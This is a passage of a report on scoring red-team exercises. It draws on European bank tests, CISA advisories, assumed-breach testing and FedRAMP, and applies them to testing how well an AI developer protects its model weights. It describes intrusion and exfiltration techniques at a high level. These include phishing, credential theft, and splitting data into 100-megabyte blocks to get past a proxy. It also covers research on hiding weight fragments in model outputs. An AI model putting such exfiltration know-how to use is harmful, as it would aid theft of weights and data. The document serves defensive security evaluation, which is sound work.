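The web shell also shows how classifying a leg-up can obscure the reason for it. mnemonic classified it as saving time and resources, but one could equally say that the bank's outer defences had worked. The ECB recognises that a red team may need help either because it has run short of time or because the bank has protected itself successfully. Norges Bank's guidance groups leg-ups by time, resources and ethics, although some of its examples plainly involve strong defences.

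If the red team runs out of time, its failure to reach the flag in the weeks allowed doesn't prove that the flag was safe. Suppose the testers have stolen a password stored in scrambled form and need another month of computing to recover the original. A state with more computers could finish sooner. The control team can reasonably supply the password if it believes the testers would have recovered it, and a scorer can reasonably treat the step as one that a better-funded attacker would probably complete. Much the same reasoning applies when the testers lack money or equipment.

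Ethical limits prevent a TIBER red team from bribing or threatening employees, or setting off a fire alarm to empty a building. If its scenario depends on an employee who has taken a bribe, the control team can play that employee's part. This doesn't test the bank's defence against bribery, so the score for that step should be blank.

When testers receive a leg-up after a defence stops them, the bank should get credit for that defence. Anything the testers achieve after the help is conditional on an attacker getting past it.

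It can be hard to tell whether lack of time or the defence stopped a red team, since a good defence often works by taking a long time to beat. The most useful evidence is what the team was doing when it asked for help. If it had a working method and needed more weeks to finish, time was the obstacle. If every method it knew had failed, the defence was the main obstacle, though a state with two years to try might still find another way in.

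### What goes into the report

Within four weeks of the end of active testing, the red team reports which flags it did and didn't reach, which routes worked and which failed, and any leg-ups it received. The defenders then write a report listing what they detected at each step of the attack and the log entries that prove it. The two teams replay the attack together, and the bank summarises the results for the authority and plans its repairs.

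The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also calls for the testers to state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. A red team may imitate a foreign state and discover that an intermediate hacker with existing tools could have done the same. The testers should also state what they could have achieved with more time. These are judgements, but they describe how difficult the attack was, which a count of flags leaves out. The defenders' report describes how they responded.

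The European rules require the report to list any leg-ups that the control team granted. Norges Bank wants a fuller record of each one: an identifying code, a short description, the kind of help, the scenario, the reason, what the help compensates for, any condition the red team had to meet first, the date of the request and the time the help began. Its example reasons are saving time, saving resources and ethical limits. A scorer would need to add "the defence held" as a reason, or leg-ups granted because a defence succeeded will tend to be recorded as saving time.

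These tests produce findings but no pass or fail verdict. At the end, the authority signs an attestation, which confirms that the bank carried out the test properly and gives details such as the dates and the functions in scope. The attestation doesn't have to include the number of flags reached, so a bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose testers reached none. An AI developer that wanted a pass mark for the protection of its weights would have to set one itself.

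### One test with four flags

Suppose a bank tests its payment system, and one scenario has four flags. The bank runs its scenarios at the same time, so this one lasts all 12 weeks.

| Flag | Phase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run a program on an employee's computer | In | Reached in week 2 |
| 2. Gain administrator rights on the server that staff use to manage payments | Through | Reached in week 7, after a leg-up at the end of week 6 |
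| 3. Log in to the payment gateway as an employee who can enter payments | Through | Reached in week 9, with no further help |
| 4. Redirect a planted test payment | Out | Not reached by the end of week 12 |

The leg-up gave the red team an ordinary user's login to the server, which the team turned into administrator rights in less than a week. The team failed at the fourth flag because the gateway holds any changed payment until a second employee approves it, and that employee refused.

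A simple count gives the red team three flags out of four, or 75 per cent. That figure measures how much of the route the team covered, but a reader who sees only the percentage will assume the team did so without help.

If only unaided progress counts, the red team scores one flag out of four. The count stops at the first leg-up, so it excludes flag 3. The team needed no new help to reach that flag, but got there from a server it had entered with the bank's login. This score is better evidence of what the team could do by itself, though it leaves out everything the bank learned in the second half of the test.

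Reporting the results before and after the help separately shows what the red team achieved with and without it. Before the help, the team reached one of four flags, then tried for four weeks to reach the second without success. With the login, it reached two of the remaining three in six weeks. If the control team had handed over administrator rights instead of an ordinary login, flag 2 would count as given rather than captured. The total would then fall from three of four to two of four, and the result after the help would be one of two.

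These figures don't show why the testers needed the leg-up, so the report has to give the reason. If the red team had stolen a scrambled password for the server and was still trying to crack it, the bank should assume that a stronger attacker would reach flag 3. If the plan called for bribing someone who had a login, the test gives no evidence on whether an attacker could get past that point. If the testers had the password all along, but the server also required a physical security key that they couldn't get around in four weeks, the bank's defence worked, and flags 2 and 3 show what an attacker with a key could do.

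The timing of help also affects the score. Suppose the red team would have recovered the scrambled password on its own at the end of week 8. If the control team had refused to help and the testers had then worked at the same pace, they would have reached flag 2 in week 9 and flag 3 in week 11. Their unaided score against the same defences would have been three of four instead of one. A bank can therefore lower the red team's unaided score by offering help early, which is one reason to involve the test manager in the decision and to record how long the red team had been trying.

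Without help getting past the security key, the red team's score would probably have stayed at one of four under every scoring method, and nobody would have tested whether the second employee actually checks a changed payment.

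## US government red teams that got part of the way

Some of the most detailed public accounts of red-team exercises come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It tests federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators by attacking their networks, and occasionally publishes what happened without naming the target. Operators volunteer for these tests, but a federal agency may get no warning. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, notes that CISA has published few of these accounts since the first in 2023. They show where red teams stopped and sometimes why, but there are too few to show how well American organisations are protected in general.

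In each case the red team took over the organisation's *domain*, the group in which it manages its Windows computers and user accounts. Whoever controls the domain's central server can pose as almost any employee on almost any of those computers. The usual goal is to go further and reach what CISA calls sensitive business systems, which the organisation chooses as targets. A few employees, called trusted agents, know about the test and have much the same role as the control team at a European bank.

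### An infrastructure operator in 2022

CISA's red team spent three months in 2022 attacking a large operator with sites across the United States. The team started from outside with no access and had to get into two specialised servers. It found no easy way in through any of the more than three million internet addresses in scope, so it turned to email. The team befriended some of its seven targets and invited them to a virtual meeting, which led two of them to run a malicious file (CISA, 2023). A second round of emails, aimed at employees whose accounts had more rights than they needed, gave the team access to a third computer.

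From there the team took over the domain, and then the system that the operator used to manage its employees' devices. This gave the team complete control of every workstation connected to that system. Three of those workstations were one step from the target servers, but the team reached neither server. It ran out of time on one, and a multifactor authentication prompt blocked it on the other.

The operator had done several things well. The team stole the scrambled passwords of 610 accounts that software uses to log in, but couldn't unscramble any of them. It also found no useful passwords in shared folders. However, the team saw no sign during its covert attack that anyone had noticed it.

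### A federal agency in 2023

In CISA's SILENTSHIELD programme, a red team imitates a foreign state's hackers in a long, unannounced test, then works openly with the defenders to improve their detection. In 2023, CISA tested a large civilian agency this way for about eight months, spending the last three working with the agency's defenders. The red team aimed to take over the agency's domain and look for routes into other networks.

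The team got in through a web server that the agency had left unpatched. It soon controlled the whole Solaris section of the network, including sensitive databases, but had no login for the Windows section. Meanwhile, it sent phishing emails, and one employee fell for them. In the Windows section, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left in an open shared folder. Two of the accounts had had the same password for more than eight years. Using these accounts, the team took control of the domain and confirmed that it could reach the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. It then moved into a computer at another federal organisation.

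The agency's software and staff noticed some of the team's activity during the covert phase, although CISA's summary says the team went undetected. Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, but staff didn't always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange activity on the Solaris machines, while the team watched them, reinstalled its tools under new names and carried on. The administrators never told the agency's security operations centre, which was responsible for responding to attacks and learned of the test when CISA announced it five months in. It would be better to record who noticed what, and whether that hindered the attacker, than to score detection as a single yes or no.

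### An infrastructure operator in the 2024 advisory

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test of about three months at another infrastructure operator. The goal was again to reach a set of sensitive business systems, and the targets later included a network of operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes.

The team emailed 13 employees. One opened the malicious files, but the computer's security software blocked them. The team then found a web shell on a public server, probably left behind by someone the operator had invited to look for flaws. Through it, the team reached a storage area holding hundreds of users' files, where it collected 61 private login keys and a working password. About two weeks after getting in, it controlled the domain. One poorly protected management server also gave it complete control of six sensitive systems. The team later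 reached a screen for monitoring the industrial equipment and a database of its readings, but never found a route to the equipment itself.

The red team told the trusted agents about the web shell at once because real attackers could also have used it. The official warning that followed prompted this operator's defenders to start searching. They declared an incident a week after taking the site off the internet, and over several weeks they reduced the team's access to four computers. The team had to spend much of its time rebuilding its access, but it still got into some of the sensitive systems. Eventually, the team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders would stand down, and from then on the defenders only reported what they saw.

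The test conditions therefore helped both sides. The red team reported its own way in, which a real attacker wouldn't have done, and without that report the defenders might have taken much longer to start looking. The defenders then helped the team by agreeing to stop, which they wouldn't have done in a real attack. The sensitive systems that the team reached while the defenders were still resisting should count fully against the operator. Anything it reached afterwards shows only that a route existed when nobody was trying to remove the attacker.

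### The three results by stage

| | Operator tested in 2022 | Federal agency, 2023 | Operator in the 2024 advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First computer | Yes, by email | Yes, through a web server and later by email | Yes, through a leftover web shell |
| Control of the domain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive systems | No, neither of two | Yes | Yes, six and later others |
| Target beyond those | None set | Yes, a computer at another organisation | No, the industrial equipment |
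| Response to the covert attack | No sign of one | Weeks of investigation by administrators, which the security centre never heard about | Defenders removed most of the team's access, then stood down |
| Length | 3 months | 5 months covert, 3 joint | About 3 months |

A scorer who asks only whether the team reached the hardest target it was given would pass the two operators and fail the federal agency. Counting stages separates the operators, because the team got into sensitive systems at the 2024 operator but stopped one step short of them at the 2022 operator. If the scorer instead judges how well the defenders responded, the 2024 operator scores higher, even allowing for the tip about the web shell.

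The defenders' response is a better guide than the outcome to which operator would cope with a longer attack. At the 2022 operator, the red team had reached positions next to both target servers and nobody was looking for it, so a real intruder could have stayed for a fourth month. At the 2024 operator, an intruder would have had to keep replacing the access that the defenders removed. The outcome still matters because six compromised systems are a real loss, even when the defenders respond well.

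The federal test shows how easily an outcome score can depend on luck. If that one employee had ignored the email and the test had ended soon afterwards, the agency would have kept control of its domain and could have claimed success, even though the red team already had months of access to sensitive databases on the Solaris machines. A developer that counts only exfiltration of the weights as failure runs the same risk, since a lucky escape would get the same score as a sound defence.

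### Thirteen attempts to get caught

When a covert red team goes unnoticed, it's hard to tell whether the defenders were poor or the team hid very well. CISA therefore adds a second phase in which the team tries to be noticed by performing deliberately suspicious acts, called measurable events, from computers it already controls. For the 2022 test, CISA listed 13 events and the response it expected to each, then recorded how the operator actually responded.

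For example, the team scanned the internal network, created new administrator accounts, and sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside computer. It also ran simulated ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them) that did not encrypt anything.

Ten of the 13 events drew no reaction, including the transfer of the gigabyte of data out of the network. In the other three, staff isolated a computer and sent it for forensic examination after it began collecting information about the whole domain, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four users reported the fake ransomware. CISA's summary that the operator failed to detect the team even when the team was trying to provoke a response therefore slightly overstates the failure.

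The exfiltration event is the most interesting for scoring partial progress because it tested the last stage of the attack on its own. The red team never reached either target server, so its covert attack did not show what would have happened if it had tried to take data out. An AI developer could run a similar test by having its testers send a large dummy file out of the research cluster, whether or not they reach the cluster unaided.

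At the 2024 operator, a web proxy, which filters traffic on its way to the internet, probably blocked the gigabyte when the team sent it in one piece. The team then sent it in blocks of 100 megabytes, and all of it got out. Hours later, the defenders blocked the server the team used to control its tools and removed the team from the compromised computer. That was too late to protect a gigabyte, but a two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, so a response within hours might stop the theft partway through or come just after it had finished. For a file of that size, a scorer should record how much data had left when the defenders acted.

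In the same test, the team created new accounts with full control of the domain, and nobody reacted because somebody had switched off the alert for this. The operator switched the alert on, the team repeated the event, and the alert appeared. The fair score is still a miss, but the second attempt shows that the operator fixed the problem, which is worth recording separately.

CISA also warns that the team couldn't fully see how the operator responded and had no independent observers to help judge the response. The operator reported the same reaction to two events, a scan of the internal network and a survey of the domain. In both cases, it said it had spotted a surveying tool and blocked one of the team's control servers. The team temporarily lost six important servers as a result, but the operator never reported noticing the scan. Counting reactions would therefore give the operator two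 points for one discovery.

Measurable events can expose a weak defence more reliably than they can prove a strong one. Defenders who miss an attacker trying to be caught will almost certainly miss a careful one, but catching a noisy attacker doesn't show that they would catch a quieter one. The SILENTSHIELD team tested detection more loosely. After achieving its main goals, it began imitating less skilled attackers to attract attention. When it told the agency's security centre about the test, nobody there had asked whether the suspicious activity was CISA's, and nobody appeared to be investigating it.

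### Blocked, or out of time

A red team's failure to get further doesn't show that the defences work if the team ran out of time or was restricted by the rules of engagement (the agreed limits on what it may do). CISA writes more candidly than most about why the team stopped, but several of the stops are still hard to classify.

The 2022 operator's two servers get the same score in a stage count, since the team reached neither. But for one of them, there is little evidence that it was protected. Documents on an administrator's computer showed that the operator trusted connections from a certain range of addresses at a cloud company, and the team rented an address in that range. It confirmed that the administrator's computer could connect to this address and planned to work back from there to the server, but the first phase ended before it could do so. CISA calls the plan "viable" in its summary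 and "seemingly viable" further on. The second wording is safer, because the last few steps could have failed. The server should be scored "not tested", and any calculation should treat the attempt as incomplete rather than as a successful defense.

On the other server, a required code did keep the team out. The team had passwords that it thought might work, but it didn't have the code. It also had possible ways around the code but no time left to try them. This is good evidence that the server was safe from somebody with only a stolen password, but much weaker evidence that it was safe from an attacker who could spend another month on the problem. The team had also tried to log in to this server from a different employee's computer, but failed and never worked out why. It may have had the wrong password, or a defence may have stopped it, so a scorer can only mark that attempt "unknown".

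At the federal agency, the team couldn't cross from the Solaris section to the Windows section at first because it had no Windows login. CISA thinks a real attacker could probably have got one by guessing passwords for long enough or finding some that had leaked elsewhere. Once the team had logins from its other route, it confirmed that it could cross between the two sections without anybody noticing. The lack of a login gave the agency some extra time, which is useful if somebody spends it looking for the intruder. The agency's administrators did look, but their findings never reached the people who could have acted on them.

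The security software that blocked the emailed files at the 2024 operator also deserves qualified credit. The operator ran two such products on its workstations. The red team knew about one from public sources, but the other blocked the files, and the team didn't learn of that one until they were inside the network. An attacker who found out about it could test files against it beforehand. The product also raised an alert, but nobody read it, so the team was free to try another way in.

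The same operator's industrial equipment is the hardest case. The team searched for a route to it and didn't find one, which suggests that the equipment was well separated from the rest of the network. But the team abandoned its work on the monitoring screen because little time remained. Earlier, it had taken over administrators' computers in the hope that somebody would carry one into a more sensitive network, but it lost contact with them after several weeks and never learned why. A failed search is some evidence of protection, and longer, more thorough searches are stronger evidence, so a reader needs to know how many days the team spent searching and which routes it ruled out.

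CISA attributes none of these stops to the rules of engagement. In the 2024 exercise, the rules instead kept the red team in the network. The defenders noticed unusual logins from the management server that led to the six sensitive systems, and the trusted agents then told them that the activity was part of a test. CISA says that in a real attack the operator would have had to shut that server down, which would have done considerable harm to its business. This is a weak reason to credit the defenders with a block, because the team had proved its control of the sensitive systems a week before the trusted agents stepped in, and a thief who only needed to copy a file would have had enough time to do so.

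### One attack on two organisations in 2026

In August 2026, CISA published an account of two tests it had run at the same time with nearly identical methods, one at a government organisation and one at a water utility. Both began with phishing emails that gave the red team control of employees' workstations.

At the government organisation, nobody responded to the alerts that the red team set off. The team got into the security staff's email and watched the alerts arrive. Thousands of false alarms, some marked as more serious, had hidden the real ones. At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security staff cut off their computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

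Because the defenders had caught the team so early, the utility's trusted agents then gave the team a computer with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. From there, the team gained more privileges and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. The defenders caught the team again on a machine that controls access to the industrial equipment, and isolated that machine.

Starks reported this as a pass for the water utility and a fail for the government organisation, based on whether they detected and stopped the attack. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, counted both as failures because the team gained full control of both domains. WaterISAC, the water industry's own security body, called the utility's results encouraging in *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), but acknowledged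 that the team eventually gained full control there.

Paganini's version is accurate about what the red team held at the end, but misleading about how easily an outsider could have got there. The utility's defenders had beaten the team, which took the domain only after the utility let it back in. Starks's version is fairer to the defenders, though a reader who stopped at the word "passes" would miss the weaknesses that the second half of the test exposed. Both organisations had underestimated the risks to their cloud systems, and neither had a process for cancelling stolen login tokens, which let an attacker stay logged in without a password. If the test had ended when the utility cut off the third computer, the red team would have had little chance to find those problems.

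## Tests that begin with a granted foothold

At the water utility, the red team took control of the domain only after the utility had given it a computer to work from. Many organisations start their tests at that point. In an assumed-breach test, the client gives the red team a foothold inside its systems on the first day, such as one ordinary employee's computer, and the test measures what the team can do from there. Leg-ups in European bank tests serve a similar purpose, but the red team normally has to try the step itself first.

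### Setting up the test

The client and the testers begin with a story about how an attacker got in, because the story determines the foothold. *Assumed Breach* (Lang, 2024) describes the versions of this test that the US security company TrustedSec sells. Their stories include a break-in from the internet, a malicious insider, a deceived employee, stolen credentials and a lost laptop. Lang leaves out ransomware and data theft because an attacker does those things after getting in. The client therefore chooses the attacker's starting point and goal separately, and can test several goals from the same laptop.

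The client then grants only the access that the intruder in the scenario would have. If the scenario is a hacked website, TrustedSec asks the client to run the testers' program on the web server under the website's own account, which can normally do much less than an administrator's. For a stolen laptop login, the account should have the permissions of a real job. Extra privileges can accidentally let the team skip a stage. A team that starts with administrator rights on a laptop can often copy other people's passwords from its memory immediately, and the test won't show whether an ordinary intruder could have gained those rights.

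The next step is to set a goal. SpecterOps, another US company that sells these tests, agrees on one with each client, such as reaching sensitive data or a critical system. For an AI developer, the goal could be to reach the planted file from the invented exercise.

The two sides also have to decide whether the red team must avoid detection. TrustedSec offers one test in which the client sets its security software to allow the testers' program, and another in which the testers have to evade that software. The first takes at least two weeks and the second at least three. In the first, the client can't learn anything from a lack of alerts from the laptop's security software, because the client set it to allow the program. The client can still learn whether anybody notices what the team does afterwards.

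The report has to state the granted foothold along with the result, as in "An attacker who controlled a recruiter's laptop could copy the planted file out in nine days." The sentence "The red team stole the file in nine days" omits that the client gave the team control of the laptop.

### Why testers start inside

The practical argument for granting a foothold is that it saves time. According to SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), breaking in can use up much of a test and leave the client knowing little about what an attacker could do next. Lang adds that better detection has slowed red teams. They now need more time to stay hidden, and some security products spend weeks or months learning what each user normally does. Some clients will pay for a test lasting several months, but many can't afford one. The bank whose testers spent weeks looking for a flaw in a few web servers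 had much the same problem.

The other argument is that attackers will sometimes get in whatever the defender does. SpecterOps calls breaches "a matter of when, not if" and quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, making the same point.

Both companies sell assumed-breach tests, so they have an interest in this conclusion. A test that starts inside is easier to schedule and more likely to produce a dramatic report. But a seller could also charge for the extra months a full attack takes, and SpecterOps does test entry for clients whose main concern is their exposure to the internet. People with nothing to sell also support the conclusion. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether military systems work under realistic conditions. Its summary of cyber assessments for fiscal year 2022 concludes that years of testing support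 the assumption that adversaries have already breached the department's networks. CISA's red teams also got onto at least one computer in every case described above.

This evidence justifies testing what happens after entry, but it doesn't show that keeping attackers out is hopeless. An AI developer that loses a laptop once in five years is much safer than one that loses a laptop every month, but an assumed-breach test would give both the same result if their internal defences were equal.

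### Is a granted foothold fair?

When a red team takes the planted file, the head of security may object that the team cheated by bypassing the email filters and staff training on which the company has spent heavily.

Starting a red team inside the network is fair as long as the team doesn't claim to have broken in. An assumed-breach test gives the team no credit for the foothold and doesn't assess the email filters, which a malicious employee wouldn't have to get past anyway. The result is misleading only if someone later quotes it without saying that the foothold was granted, which can easily happen when a long report is reduced to one line in a board presentation.

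The objection that a granted foothold differs from one an attacker has earned is harder to answer. Some of the differences help the red team. A real intruder may leave a trail on the way in that defenders can follow, such as failed logins or a malicious email that a suspicious colleague reports, but a granted foothold leaves none. If the water utility's test had started with the computer that the utility later provided, nobody would have seen how quickly its staff cut off the first three, which was the best evidence in the utility's favour. A cooperative employee can also help by leaving the laptop switched on and restarting the testers' program if it crashes.

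Other differences put the red team at a disadvantage. Lang won't accept a spare laptop with a generic account for the stealthy version of the test, because attackers learn a lot from a machine that somebody uses every day. In the invented exercise, the team reached the research cluster using credentials the engineer had saved. A new laptop would have had none, and the developer might have passed for that reason alone. A real attacker also chooses the victim. TrustedSec prefers to start from an employee outside the IT department, whereas a spy after model weights would look for somebody who works with them. The spy may also have spent months researching the company and keep a second foothold in reserve.

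The result can therefore be too harsh or too lenient on the defender, and both errors can affect the same test. Using a real employee's working laptop removes some of these errors. For the rest, the testers should write down how the foothold differs from an earned one and which way each difference probably skews the result. If another test has reached a similar laptop from outside, the client can also compare the two tests and check whether the alerts from the break-in would have exposed the attacker.

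### Outsiders, nearsiders and insiders

US military testers deal with part of this problem by varying the starting position. *2023 Cybersecurity Tech Program abstract descriptions* (2023), from ITEA, a professional association for people who test complex systems, includes an account by a team that assesses aircraft, satellites, radar and seaborne weapons. The team tests as a malicious insider, who abuses legitimate access, and as an unauthorised intruder, who may be an "outsider" starting with no access or a "nearsider". A nearsider has no right to use the system but starts close to it, like a visitor who has no login but can plug a device into a socket in the building.

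Comparing results from different starting positions helps to identify which defence matters. If an outsider makes no progress in three weeks but a nearsider takes over the system in two days, the system depends heavily on its outer boundary, and its owner should worry about visitors and contractors. If the nearsider also fails and only the insider succeeds, the login controls are probably providing much of the protection. A test from only one position couldn't distinguish these cases.

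Varying the starting position doesn't make the red team more capable, however. DOT&E warned in the same period that shortages of people and resources limited the department's ability to test against red teams portraying foreign states. Even if a developer's hired testers fail from every starting position, a state's attackers might be skilled enough to succeed.

### The starting points that FedRAMP used to prescribe

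FedRAMP is the US government programme that vets cloud services before federal agencies use them. Its penetration tests don't require stealth, but they are an unusually detailed example of tests with fixed starting positions. The programme's June 2022 guidance (FedRAMP, 2022) required assessors to cover six kinds of attack unless one didn't apply or an official approved an exception.

| Attack | What the assessors start with |
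|---|---|
| From outside, against the provider's staff | Phishing emails that the provider's filters let through |
| From outside, against the cloud service | A list of everything reachable from the internet, with blocking tools bypassed |
| From a customer's account, against the provider's management systems | The highest privileges any customer can have |
| From one customer's account, against another's | Two full customer accounts on the live service |
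| Through a mobile app | A typical phone or tablet with the app |
| Through software installed at the customer's site | The installed software |

The phishing test is an example of scoring a stage when the client has granted the one before it. The provider lets the email through, so the assessors score only what the employee does and make no finding about the provider's filters. FedRAMP counted any data typed into the fake login page, even a made-up password, as a failure of the phishing test, and the assessors still had to report the numbers and justify how serious they were. FedRAMP also told assessors to give a compromise a higher risk rating if it started from the public internet, so a finding's severity depended partly on how much access the attacker needed at the outset.

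To simulate malicious insiders, the assessors first tried to get through the access controls around the service without a login, according to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Whether or not they succeeded, they were then given a connection inside the boundary and looked for weaknesses there. An AI developer could do the same, to credit the outer defence if it held and still test the inner one.

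The 2022 FedRAMP guidance had already dropped the test most relevant to an AI developer, an attack on the management systems that started inside the provider's corporate network. Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments, labelled it "Assume Breach" and said it tested what would happen to agency data if an attacker controlled the workstation of an employee who supported the cloud service. Schellman found that this attack raised more questions and concerns than any other. Coalfire, another assessor, welcomed its removal because it had always been hard to coordinate, but that is a poor reason to stop testing one of the most likely ways into a company.

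FedRAMP's current text no longer prescribes a starting position and lets each provider decide how often to test and which systems to include. The old rule, which myctrl.tools' *CA-8 Penetration Testing* reproduces, required a test at least once a year and pointed to the penetration test guidance. Providers in the two higher security classes must also run red-team exercises, but they choose the exercises. Existing providers move to the new approach at the first independent assessment they complete after 1 January 2027, so some may stay on the old one well into that year.

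FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) justifies the wider change by arguing that a minimum requirement becomes a ceiling. If providers must do something every 30 days, they promise exactly that, even when they normally do it daily. The same could well happen with starting positions, since a provider has little reason to pay for a test that isn't on the list. But a provider that chooses freely can start its testers wherever its defences are strongest, and two providers' results are then comparable only if both disclose where the testers began.

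FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), which covers penetration tests, also says that providers should not weaken security to make an assessment easier. The 2022 guidance had required them to bypass their own filters. The new position is closer to that of the European bank tests, where the control team may hand over an account but may not disable a defence. The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027.

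### Four tests for an AI developer

The invented developer could use four starting positions to find out which of its defences protect the weights. In each test, the red team tries to get a readable copy of a planted dummy model to a server outside the company. The dummy should be as large as a real model, because a small file would get past controls that might stop a two-terabyte transfer. The security staff don't know about the tests, and the testers have to avoid detection.

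TrustedSec's closest equivalents for the laptop, research account and server each last at least three weeks. At three weeks each, running the four tests one after another would take 12 weeks, which is also the minimum for a European bank test. If one red team runs them all, it should do the test with the weakest starting position first, because an administrator's view of the cluster would reveal too much. Using separate teams would avoid this problem but cost more.

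**An employee's laptop.** The team starts with control of a recruiter's laptop, with the recruiter's ordinary rights, while the recruiter keeps using it. The test could reveal a path from the general office network to the research cluster, such as a shared folder containing a password, and show whether anyone would notice an intruder following it. It couldn't show how often attackers take over a laptop, or what they would find on the laptop of someone who works on the models.

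**A research account.** The team gets a standard research laptop and the login of a researcher who can run jobs on the cluster but has no permission to read the planted model. This imitates a stolen login or a dishonest researcher. The test could show whether a job can reach files that its owner shouldn't see, and whether people leave more powerful credentials in shared code. If the developer also supplies the second login factor, the test can't show whether that factor would have stopped a thief.

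**A cluster administrator's account.** If administrators at this company can open every file on the cluster, the red team can read the weights from the start, and the test is whether it can get them out. The test could show whether a large transfer needs a second person's approval, and whether the administrator can delete the logs that would reveal it. A failure by the red team is more reassuring here than in the first two tests, because an attacker who starts with a recruiter's laptop would have to do much more work and still get past the same exit controls. But the test doesn't measure how hard it is to become an administrator, and the weights may also exist outside the cluster, in a backup or on the machines that serve customers.

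**An inference server** runs the model to answer customers' requests, so it has to hold the weights in usable form. The developer takes one such server out of service, loads the dummy model and runs the testers' program under the same account as the software that serves the model. A production machine is better than a laboratory copy because FedRAMP found that test environments are rarely identical to the live service. The test could show how much data the team can get out before a limit or an alert stops it, and whether the team can move to other servers. It couldn't show how likely an attacker is to get onto the server, and without real customer traffic a transfer might be easier or harder to spot.

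The server test needs an extra precaution because the limit on outgoing data may be an inference server's main defence against theft of the weights. Lang notes that a client may have to open its firewall so that a program on a web server can contact the testers. On an inference server, any such exception should allow only the small amount of traffic the team needs to send commands, and the team shouldn't use it to move the weights.

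The stages from the original exercise now look like this:

| Starting position | Control a laptop | Reach the cluster | Read the weights | Get them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | Granted | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| Research account | Granted | Granted | Scored | Scored |
| Administrator's account | Granted | Granted | Granted | Scored |
| Inference server | Not needed | Not needed | Granted | Scored |

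The developer can't fail a stage marked "granted", because the red team would have completed it however good the defences were. If the developer counted any red team that reads the weights as having beaten it, it would fail the last two tests as soon as they began, no matter how secure it was. A company that expected such scores would stop commissioning those tests, although they are the ones that examine its last line of defence. The developer shouldn't get credit for a granted stage either, and a report that gives the administrator test "three out of four" is counting stages that the company granted.

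Preparing a foothold can still produce a real finding. If the developer sets up the recruiter's account and discovers that recruiters can already log in to the cluster, it should record this serious mistake as a fault in its permissions. Likewise, if the security staff find the testers' program on the laptop an hour after the test begins, they deserve credit for detecting it, even though it was there by arrangement.

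The four results are most useful together. Suppose the team makes no progress from the recruiter's laptop, copies the model out in two weeks from the research account and in one day as an administrator, and fails from the inference server. The developer would learn that the controls on its inference server stopped this team, but that someone with a researcher's login could probably take the weights from the cluster. The safety of the weights would then depend largely on how hard it is to steal such a login. None of the four tests measures that, so the developer should next hire a red team to try to steal one from outside.

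## From a compromised server to stolen weights

A red team that starts on an inference server already controls a machine that holds the weights in usable form. Two papers examine how much protection remains against an attacker with this access. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) looks for a way to catch an attacker who hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) measures how much an attacker could shrink the weights before sending them. Both papers treat theft largely as a matter of time, because the attacker has to move a very large file through a connection that the defender controls.

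### Why size helps the defender

A page of English text takes up about three kilobytes, so one terabyte of weights holds as much data as about 300 million pages. A defender who knows roughly how much text its servers need to send can limit outgoing traffic to about that amount, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights out.

The times below are illustrative and assume that the thief can use the whole connection without interruption. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8,000 seconds.

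| Outgoing speed | One terabyte | The same model, sixteen times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |

A bandwidth limit gives defenders more time to react. At a gigabit per second, they need someone on duty overnight, but at a megabit per second they can miss the theft for several weeks and still stop it, as long as someone eventually investigates.

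The limit has to apply to all the servers together. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server could send one megabit per second, they would send out a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes.

A popular chatbot also can't run on one megabit per second. Brown and colleagues assume a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, or about three terabytes a day in total. Their example model has 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, which take up 3.6 terabytes. A thief who could somehow use all of that traffic would need little more than a day to copy the weights. The model's size is therefore a strong defence for a research cluster that sends out very little data, but a busy public service needs other defences as well.

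### Outgoing limits at Anthropic and in the SL5 standard

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, as part of a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company's systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests somebody is stealing weights. In a longer report on the same safeguards, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower them until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being caught. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

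Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a more modest claim, that the limits make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The limits are one of ten notable controls, which also include a second employee's approval for access to the weights and a rule that rejects stolen credentials used from unapproved locations. Anthropic doesn't claim that all ten together would stop skilled state hackers or well-placed insiders.

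Neither report says what the limit is. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company redacts some of its plans partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. That is reasonable, but an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take without knowing the speed the limit allows. A red team working for the company could measure that speed and report it privately.

The February list is no longer the latest. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the next risk report to 14 August. A review of that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that worries about AI models' hacking abilities shaped its appendix on weight security.

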